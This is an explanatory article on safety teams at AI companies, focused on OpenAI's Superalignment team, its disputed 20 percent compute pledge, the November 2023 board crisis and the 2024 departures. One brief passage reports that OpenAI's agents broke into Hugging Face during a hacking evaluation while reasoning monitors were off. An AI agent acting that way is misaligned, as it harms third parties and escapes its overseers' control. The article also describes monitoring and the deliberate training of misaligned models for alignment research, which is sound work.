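# Safety team resources and departures at AI companies: product pressure, competition and governance

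## What counts as safety resources, and three explanations for their loss

Companies that build large AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, employ staff to keep those systems from doing harm. Since 2020, several have closed safety teams, given them fewer resources than promised, or lost the people who ran them. Many of those who left said their employers had put products ahead of safety. The companies have mostly replied that the safety work continues in other teams or under other names.

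Safety resources are the people, compute, time and decision-making authority that a company gives to work on making its AI systems safe. Compute means the chips and running time that a company uses to train, test and operate its models.

### Kinds of safety work

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) calls a system misaligned if it does not reliably act in ways that promote human intentions and well-being. He considered every advanced system of the time misaligned to some degree. Alignment research is largely experimental, and a result may take years to reach a product, if it ever does. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which existed from July 2023 to May 2024, worked on aligning systems much smarter than people.

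Dangerous-capability evaluation happens much closer to the launch date. Staff test, usually before release, whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack. The company reports the results in a system card, the safety report released with a new model. It also compares them with its safety framework, the published rules on which safeguards each level of capability requires. OpenAI's framework provides for stopping further development once a model reaches "critical" capability in cyber operations, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

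Policy and readiness staff work out what the company, governments and the public need to have in place before more capable systems arrive. Responsible-AI and ethics teams deal with harm that products already cause, such as biased outputs or privacy breaches, and often review products before they ship. Monitoring covers systems already running, whether customers use them or only the company's own researchers do.

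People call all five "safety" in public debate. A company may close its ethics team in the same year that it hires more evaluators, so its critics can accurately say that it cut safety resources while its press office accurately says that it added them.

### People, compute, time and authority

These kinds of work need the four resources in very different proportions. Alignment research needs a lot of compute because its experiments run on large models, using chips that could otherwise train the next product or serve customers. Salib notes that OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to the Superalignment team was not a trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power. Policy work needs very little compute, but it does need experienced people and executives who will act on what they write.

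Evaluators' scarce resource is time. They have to test a model between the day it is ready for testing and the day the company wants to start selling it, so an earlier launch leaves them less time unless they start sooner.

Monitoring takes engineers and compute for as long as a system runs, and it protects only the runs it covers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that they did not run on these evaluations.

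Authority is the hardest of the four to see from outside. It means that someone responsible for safety can delay or stop a release without being overruled. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board formally has this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used this power. The group also notes that the committee's members are all part-time, and it found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Without such staff, the committee would depend on what the company chooses to show it.

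### Closing a team, cutting its budget and losing its staff

A company closes a team when it removes the team from its organisation chart, though the researchers may continue the same work under another manager. A company cuts a budget when it gives the work less compute, money or time, which it can do without changing the chart. People may resign whether or not either has happened.

OpenAI went through something like all of these in the first half of 2024. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that his team had been "struggling for compute" in recent months. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it had begun to integrate the team's work into its research teams "weeks ago". If both statements are right, the shortage came before the reorganisation and cannot have been a side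 effect of it. Two members of OpenAI's governance team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, had also quit by then, which reduced that team's staff without closing it.

Closing a team can also lead people to leave the company. OpenAI had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams, and Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in 2026 that about half her team left rather than take another job there, Sarkari Forms reports. Such a closure moves some safety resources within the company and loses others, and only a count of people and tasks before and after could show how much of each.

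A company can break a pledge of resources to its safety team, which may be a serious failure, without cutting the resources the team already has. The team may receive far less than its promised share and still have more than it had the year before.

### The commercial setting since ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, began selling access to its model Claude in early 2023, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

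Less than four years later, these were very large businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), although the two have historically calculated revenue differently. Spending on data centres and other equipment has also grown. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the technology commentator Fitzgerald (2026) adds up company guidance and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026. In the third quarter alone, the four spent 84 percent as much as in all of 2024.

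Large financial commitments are one source of product pressure, the pressure inside a company to put staff, compute and time into launches and revenue. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. At the end of November 2026, its annualised revenue was nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, according to an unnamed person cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). According to the same report, the company is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in 2027.

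Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. A promise made on the day of a share sale is weak evidence of future conduct, but outsiders can compare later launches with it.

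None of this by itself shows that safety work lost resources. According to Anews, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was roughly 13 times its level a year earlier. A company growing at that rate can multiply its safety spending and still give safety a smaller share of its spending. People can therefore disagree about the same accounts, depending on whether they care about safety's share or the total spent on it.

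### OpenAI's nonprofit control and the crisis of November 2023

Much of the argument about OpenAI's safety teams depends on the company's unusual legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By its definition, AGI is a highly autonomous system that can do most economically valuable work better than people, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

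In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and kept the nonprofit in control. Most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in the business, Salib explains, and their first duty was to safe AGI, not to shareholders. They could dismiss the chief executive, and they could declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, at which point Microsoft, its main partner, would lose any further right to the technology. Investors' returns were capped at 100 times their original stake, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

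On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no example and did not mention safety in their statement, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Board Fires CEO Sam Altman* reproduces.

Their fuller reasons came out mainly in 2026, in the press and at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns its rival xAI. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever, who was both a director and chief scientist, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

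In one of the incidents, which directly concerned safety, Microsoft released an early ChatGPT model in India before the mandatory safety review was complete. Altman did not mention this during many hours of briefing the board, and McCauley learned of it from an employee as she left the meeting. The New Yorker reported the incident in an April 2026 article, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*.

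Altman gave a different account, telling the court that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, but that verdict did not settle who was right about the 2023 dismissal.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Investors pressed for his return. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, prepared to join Microsoft, and the vast majority of employees said they would quit unless the board reversed its decision, according to DailyAI. Not all of them were defending his record; Campbell testified that she signed the staff letter because she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

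OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November with a new three-member board that kept only Adam D'Angelo from the old one. *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023) reported that Microsoft, which held 49 percent of the for-profit arm, gained a non-voting board observer. McCauley and Helen Toner left the board. Salib sees this as a defeat for the board's safety-minded members. McCauley's later testimony supports this reading, though the directors' announcement had cited only a lack of candour. At the least, the nonprofit's legal right to dismiss a chief executive was little use against employees who could leave together for a large partner.

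In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission as well as its owners' interests. The change removed the ceiling on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the corporation, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation still appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them.

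The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval the restructuring needed, also secured a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but lists this duty and the safety committee's power to halt a release as the most important protections that survived.

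But the same people hold almost every seat on both boards. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose companies are also OpenAI customers. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

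### Three explanations

Under the competition explanation, rivalry between developers lowers safety investment at all of them. A company that tests for longer, or gives more of its chips to alignment research, risks falling behind one that does not, so even managers who would prefer caution cut back on safety work. In 2024, Salib described OpenAI and its competitors as racing to build the most capable and autonomous systems they could.

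According to the governance explanation, the losses come from the leadership, board, ownership or culture of particular firms, and a better-run company facing the same rivals could have kept its promises. Amodei put it bluntly in notes from his time at OpenAI, which The New Yorker obtained: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Amodei now runs OpenAI's chief competitor, so he is not neutral, but Sutskever came to a similar view while still on OpenAI's board.

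Both explanations can be true, since competition may put pressure on every company while its leaders decide how far to give in. The reorganisation explanation is that safety work has not been reduced, because closing a named safety team mostly moves the work elsewhere in the company. Google and Meta have also dispersed such teams, and Axios reports that the companies all argue that the work should be done throughout the firm rather than by a separate team. Critics answer that a dedicated team is the best way to ensure that safety work gets resources and influence over decisions.

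## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the 20 percent compute pledge

The Superalignment team was the kind of dedicated safety team these critics want, and OpenAI launched it with a public pledge of 20 percent compute. OpenAI later closed the team, and people who worked there said it had received a small fraction of the compute they expected. Outsiders can compare those accounts with the 20 percent figure, but OpenAI worded the pledge so loosely that people still disagree about what it meant.

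### The announcement of July 2023

Altman first talked about endowing a prize, but over several meetings in the spring of 2023 he came to favor an in-house team, according to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes. The magazine estimated that the compute OpenAI then promised was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

Leike and Sutskever wrote OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July. They argued that existing alignment techniques depended on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years, and they added in a footnote that success would also require convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the problems had been solved.

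The pledge appears twice in the announcement. In the opening paragraph, Leike and Sutskever introduced the new team and said that OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they repeated the 20 percent of compute "secured to date" and added that OpenAI would use it "over the next four years" to work out how to align superintelligence. There they called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said they expected many teams to contribute.

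Under the pledge's wording, the Superalignment team was the main recipient of the compute but not necessarily the only one. The pledge's purpose was narrower than safety in general. Leike and Sutskever wrote that the team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and other harms.

Most people thought the promise was large. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured "over the next four years", leaving out the words "to date". Without those words, the pledge sounds like a share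 of all the compute OpenAI would have until 2027, rather than a share of what it already had.

Leike later told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". He was working for a competitor by then and had reasons to be bitter. But if he was right, the promise helped OpenAI keep researchers who might have gone elsewhere, even before the company had spent any of the compute.

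### An automated alignment researcher

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, make sure it was aligned, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to help align more capable successors. The team did not plan to work out directly how to control a superintelligent system. Leike said in a 2023 interview that people alive today might never solve that problem, and that aligning the next generation of models was much easier.

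OpenAI divided the work on this first automated researcher into three parts. The first was to develop a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge. The team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight, and to study how models apply what they learn under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise. The second part was to check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. The third was to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and test whether the team's methods caught them.

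That last step uses compute on training runs whose products nobody will ever sell.

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, in the paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The problem of people supervising systems smarter than themselves was still years away, so Collin Burns and colleagues designed an experiment they could run immediately, using a small AI model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superintelligent system.

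The researchers first trained the small model on a task using correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, getting a fair number of them wrong, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do. If the large model only learned to copy the small model's labels, it would perform no better than the small model. If it used the labels as a hint about what the task was and then drew on its own greater knowledge, it would come closer to the copy trained on correct answers.

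To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the two the large model recovered:

share of gap recovered = (score with weak supervision − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

Suppose, using invented scores, that the small model gets 60 percent of answers right and the large model gets 90 percent after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 percent after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the two models' scores, or half the gap.

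The team also found a figure of roughly half on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, supervised GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The figure rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own confident answers when they differed from its supervisor's. This was encouraging but far from a solution. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies align their products. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 had imitated a small model's.

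The paper's experiments required training GPT-4 repeatedly, so the team had a useful amount of compute in the second half of 2023. But a source who knew the team's work told Fortune that the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

### Refused requests

OpenAI budgeted compute by team and reassessed the budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra time on graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the Superalignment team did badly under both arrangements. Fortune published the article four days after Leike explained his resignation.

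Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. They also said that executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

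A member of the team had given the news site TechCrunch much the same account, saying that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute and that this blocked the team's work. In the article, which OODA Loop reposted, TechCrunch named the refusals as one of the issues that led several members to resign.

Almost two years later, in a passage quoted by thezvi, The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at between one and two percent of the company's compute. One researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

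If that is right, the percentage may overstate the team's share of computing power. In a hypothetical case where the team had 2 percent of the chips and they ran at a third of the speed of the rest, it would have had about 0.7 percent of the computing power. The sources did not explain how they had counted, so they may already have allowed for this.

The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but did not offer its own figure for the team's share of compute.

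The New Yorker reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If the magazine's paraphrase of her reply is accurate, one of the executives who decided on the team's requests thought OpenAI had publicly promised something it could not deliver, and she said so only in private.

The six people who spoke to Fortune and the four who spoke to The New Yorker may overlap, since the team was small, so they can't be counted as ten separate sources. All of them saw the matter from the side that wanted more compute, as research teams usually do. Nobody has published OpenAI's allocation records. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so they stayed anonymous, which makes it harder to judge what they knew.

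Even so, the accounts agree that the team received far less compute than it had been led to expect. Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name. OpenAI, which has the records, did not give Fortune a figure that could have settled the matter.

### When the shortage began

Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing. Five said that the team's problems getting compute grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever. He had voted to dismiss Altman, and although he remained an employee until May 2024, he never came back to work after Altman's return. People familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Sutskever had no access to that work and did not help direct it after that Thanksgiving, although some reports said he was leading the team remotely. They considered him the only member with enough standing inside the company to win arguments over compute.

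One source disputed this, saying the team had faced the problem from the start, so Sutskever's role in the dismissal could not have caused it.

The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem. A problem that grew worse in November must have existed before then. All the sources, including the five, also said the team *never* had anything near 20 percent, and that includes the four months when Sutskever was still a director, chief scientist and joint head of the team. Murati's reported remark also suggests an earlier problem, because a commitment that had never been realistic was already unrealistic in July.

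It seems most likely that from the beginning OpenAI gave the team much less compute than it expected, and that the shortage began to seriously damage the team's research after the crisis. Leike's May 2024 post supports this timing for the damage, since he wrote about the past few months. The weak-to-strong paper is also consistent with it, since the team must have done most of that work before the crisis.

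A shortage that started in July 2023 cannot have been a punishment for the attempt to remove Altman that November. It is easier to explain by demand for chips from ChatGPT and the next models, as the competition explanation would predict, or by a failure of governance, in which leaders made a promise without planning how to supply the compute. The worsening after November looks more like internal politics. If a team's share of compute depends on one person's influence, its budget is not secure, even when the company has promised it publicly. OpenAI's quarterly allocations from the third quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2024 would show how much each of these contributed, if the company published them.

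### The resignations

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Leike followed within hours.

The two men left in very different tones. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike at first gave no reasons for leaving, but on 17 May he gave several in a thread on X.

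He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time and the disagreement had reached a breaking point. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, and its work had become increasingly hard to do. In the sentence that made the headlines, he wrote that at the company as a whole, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

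Leike also listed areas where he thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes the list: security, monitoring, preparedness, adversarial robustness (keeping a model safe when someone is trying to make it misbehave), alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. Much of this work lay outside his own team. His complaint therefore covered OpenAI's other safety work too, and the company could not answer him simply by pointing to it.

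Leike did not mention the 20 percent pledge, give any figures or name Altman in the thread. The claim that OpenAI had broken a specific promise came from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The thread supports that claim only in part, because Leike confirmed a shortage of compute but did not compare it with what the company had promised.

Altman replied the same day that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do", and promised a longer post, according to Axios. Brockman published it that Saturday, signed by both of them. They thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI, worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. They expected the future to be harder than the past. They responded to the charge that products came first by writing that "we're not sure yet when we'll reach our safety bar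 for releases", and that it was fine if this delayed launches.

Kahn read the post as putting much more weight than before on testing the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theories about how to make later ones safe. That fits the post's emphasis, since Altman and Brockman wrote of a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and what the company could learn from experience. But they also said that OpenAI would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales", and they named scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's own subjects, among the hard problems still to solve.

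Leike's former employers replied at length but did not address his complaint about compute, the one complaint that OpenAI could check against its own records.

### The closure of the team

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) first reported the closure, on the day of Leike's thread. OpenAI told Bloomberg that instead of keeping Superalignment as a standalone team, it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company reach its safety goals.

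OpenAI said it had already spent some weeks moving team members into other projects and research, according to a report by the news agency AFP, carried by Nordot. Kahn reported a different sequence, in which, after Leike's announcement, the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Both could be true if managers had started to move people before they told the whole team. The order of events still matters. If OpenAI had planned the change for weeks, it may have been a considered decision about how to organise research, and perhaps one of the reasons Leike left. If OpenAI decided after both leaders had gone, it was dealing with a team that had no leader. OpenAI has an interest in the first version and the departing staff in the second, and no published document shows which is correct.

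With about 25 researchers, the team was not small by the standards of the field. Leike had put it at around 20 people in 2023, so OpenAI does not seem to have kept it short of staff. By all accounts, the team lacked compute and, after November, someone senior to argue for it. This is a good reason to assess staff and compute separately when judging a safety budget, because headcount alone would have made the team look healthy to an outsider in early 2024.

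The reassignment is the strongest evidence for the reorganisation explanation. OpenAI did not dismiss the researchers, and those who stayed could in principle have continued the same research under other managers. Whether they did depends on how much time and compute those managers gave them, and OpenAI published nothing about either. A researcher who moves to a product group and spends most of the week on the next release is still employed by the company but does much less alignment research.

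Later that month OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions across all projects. The Superalignment team had a different job, which was to run experiments to find out how to control future systems. Fortune (2024) therefore went too far in describing the committee as a new team "with the same charge" as the one Altman had just dismantled. OpenAI may well have needed both, but the committee did not replace the experiments that OpenAI had stopped funding or never funded.

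The team had set itself four years and had worked for a little over ten months.

### What the 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The pledge might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. These options would have cost the company very different amounts.

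As a hypothetical example, suppose that all the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supply 100 units of compute a year, and that this fleet later triples in size, to 300 units a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Units a year | Share of a 100-unit fleet | Share of a 300-unit fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 fleet, every year | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
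| 20 units in total, most of them in year four | 1 in each of years one to three, then 17 | 1%, then 17% | 0.3%, then 5.7% |
| A fifth of the whole fleet as it grows | 20, rising to 60 | 20% | 20% |

The last row has the least support in the text, though many people seem to have had it in mind in 2023. "Secured to date" refers to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excludes later purchases. But a company can secure chips by signing a contract long before they arrive. If OpenAI had already signed for the capacity that would triple its fleet, it had secured 300 units a year, and a fifth of that would be 60.

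The reports contradict the first row. Twenty units a year is a fifth of the July 2023 fleet, and Kahn's sources all said the team received nothing close to that. The New Yorker's figure of one to two percent, applied to a 300-unit fleet, gives 3 to 6 units, which is also far below 20. The reports contradict the last row even more clearly.

In the second row, an even spread required 5 units, which falls within the range of 3 to 6. If OpenAI's fleet had tripled while the team existed, one to two percent of it could therefore have been enough. If the fleet had not grown, the team would have received only 1 or 2 units. For the team to receive 5, the fleet would have had to reach 250 units at two percent, or 500 at one percent. On this reading, whether OpenAI kept its promise in the first year depends on how fast it was buying chips.

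Nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the pledge as described in the third row, because the four years end in July 2027 and the company could still deliver most of the compute in the last year. If its fleet grows in the meantime, waiting would also let OpenAI keep the promise with a smaller share of its compute. With a fleet of 1,000 units, it could deliver the entire 20 units in one year using 2 percent of its compute.

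The reports are also limited because they cover only one team. Leike and Sutskever had written that many teams would contribute to superintelligence alignment. Any compute that other groups at OpenAI used for the same problem would count towards the pledge, and the sources who described the Superalignment team's budget may not have known about it. Kahn's article and The New Yorker's figure are strong evidence that the team did not receive a fifth of OpenAI's compute, but they do not show what share the company as a whole used for the problem.

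A lawyer could defend OpenAI with the readings that require little compute, but the people involved did not behave as if they believed them. Leike probably would not have written in 2023 that the pledge was "not a small amount" if he had expected less than 2 percent of a growing fleet. Murati's reported answer is stronger evidence. On the second reading, OpenAI owed the team about what it was already getting, so an executive who understood the pledge that way could have told Leike that the company was keeping it. According to The New Yorker, she told him instead that it had never been realistic, which makes sense only if she too thought OpenAI had promised a great deal.

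A vague compute pledge also harms a team, even if the company eventually provides all the compute it promised. OpenAI could have clarified its pledge in a sentence. Instead, the Superalignment team had a four-year research programme and a budget that changed every quarter. It did not know whether to expect 20 units a year or one, so it could not plan large experiments.

### The pledge restated in the summer of 2024

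On 22 July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). Their first question was whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage would be. Their footnotes cited the original announcement and Kahn's article.

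Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators on 31 July. He wrote that the previous July OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", spread over several years. He said OpenAI had "always intended" the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company, not only one team's, and was still upholding it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would keep the promise.

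Altman made the same point on X the next day, writing that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024).

In July 2023, Leike and Sutskever promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described the safety of current products as separate work that OpenAI was already doing. Kwon was right that the compute was never reserved for one team, since the announcement mentioned many teams. But under the 2024 wording, compute that OpenAI used to stop people from abusing ChatGPT would also count towards the 20 percent. Any company with a popular chatbot has to do a good deal of that work anyway, for commercial reasons.

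Kwon also changed the four years to a multi-year period, but he kept the wording that the share applied to compute OpenAI "had secured", which still allows the readings that commit OpenAI to less compute. Altman dropped both the date and the period, so his version sounds like a fifth of all the company's compute. If his statement is read literally, he promised more compute than Leike and Sutskever did, for a much broader purpose.

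The senators had paraphrased the pledge as one for "research on AI safety", which was already looser than the original, and Kwon answered in similar terms. They had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not intend to honour the pledge. Kwon said that it did, which let him avoid that part of the question, and his passage on the pledge gave no figure for what OpenAI had delivered so far.

Murati reportedly told the head of the team that the commitment had never been realistic, yet within months Kwon told the Senate that the company was upholding it. They could both have been sincere if Murati meant a fifth of the company's compute for a single research programme and Kwon meant a fifth of an older, smaller fleet for all kinds of safety work over several years. In that case, the 2024 statements do not address the complaint of the Superalignment researchers, who had been counting on the promise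 that Murati thought unrealistic.

A separate 20 percent figure has since added to the confusion. In 2026 OpenAI put the compute needed for its new safety monitoring of AI systems at 20 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent that Leike and Sutskever announced for research in 2023. Under Altman's wording of August 2024, though, OpenAI could count the monitoring towards the pledge.

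## Researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, and how far their statements can be relied on

Most of the people who described the Superalignment team's compute shortage did so anonymously, but other staff left OpenAI in 2024 and gave their reasons under their own names. Several blamed commercial priorities or the race to build AGI. Others complained about security, publishing rules or Altman's management, and one senior researcher praised OpenAI's support for alignment research when he left for a rival.

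### Kokotajlo's estimate of the losses

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, worked on governance and quit in April 2024. That August he estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported the estimate and named ten people who had left: Sutskever, Leike, the co-founder John Schulman and seven other researchers, including Collin Burns of the weak-to-strong study. If Kokotajlo's estimate included all ten and himself, they account for eleven of the roughly fourteen people no longer in that group.

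The count is based on what Kokotajlo knew about his former colleagues. He had been gone for four months by then, but he still had friends doing this work at OpenAI. A company spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not give another figure.

Kokotajlo counted only people concerned with future, much more capable systems, not staff who worked on the safety of existing products, and he did not say whether OpenAI had hired anyone new. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter included the teams responsible for guardrails, model policy and investigations, so his figure does not contradict Kokotajlo's, and comparing the two does not show whether safety staffing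 grew.

Some of the losses were probably ordinary turnover. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers from 2019 and 2020 still worked there in October 2024. On average, about a third of the remaining group left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about seven people in eight months, while Kokotajlo's figures imply a loss of about fourteen. The comparison is rough, since Lovely may have counted some authors twice and several had left together to found Anthropic. Still, it suggests that the long-term safety staff were leaving considerably faster than usual.

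Lovely himself repeated the estimate as "more than half", but 14 out of 30 is 47 percent.

Kokotajlo also told Goldman that after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, some of the people who remained moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI's reorganisation explanation may therefore be right about some of those who stayed, but it does not account for the fourteen who left.

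### Staff who blamed products or the race

Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had more and more influence over what the company considered fit to publish. He believed that people who mainly thought about AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized" as OpenAI shifted towards products.

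His concerns began before the board crisis of November 2023, and he told Goldman that he regretted not leaving earlier. The removal of the safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal".

He also gave a version of the competition explanation. He said that the views considered reasonable inside a company depend on what most people there think and on their incentives, so it was not surprising that each company racing to build AGI concluded that its own victory would be good for humanity. On this account, executives can neglect safety even if they care about it, as long as they believe a rival would be worse.

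Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that their reasons resembled his, and he described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than acting together. His interview is good evidence of his own reasons and of how many colleagues had left, but it does not establish why each of them did.

William Saunders, a researcher on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 after three years at OpenAI. He later compared the company to the builders of the Titanic and said it put new products first. In September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that there were long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim is more useful than the Titanic comparison because OpenAI or an outside investigator could check it against the company's access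 records.

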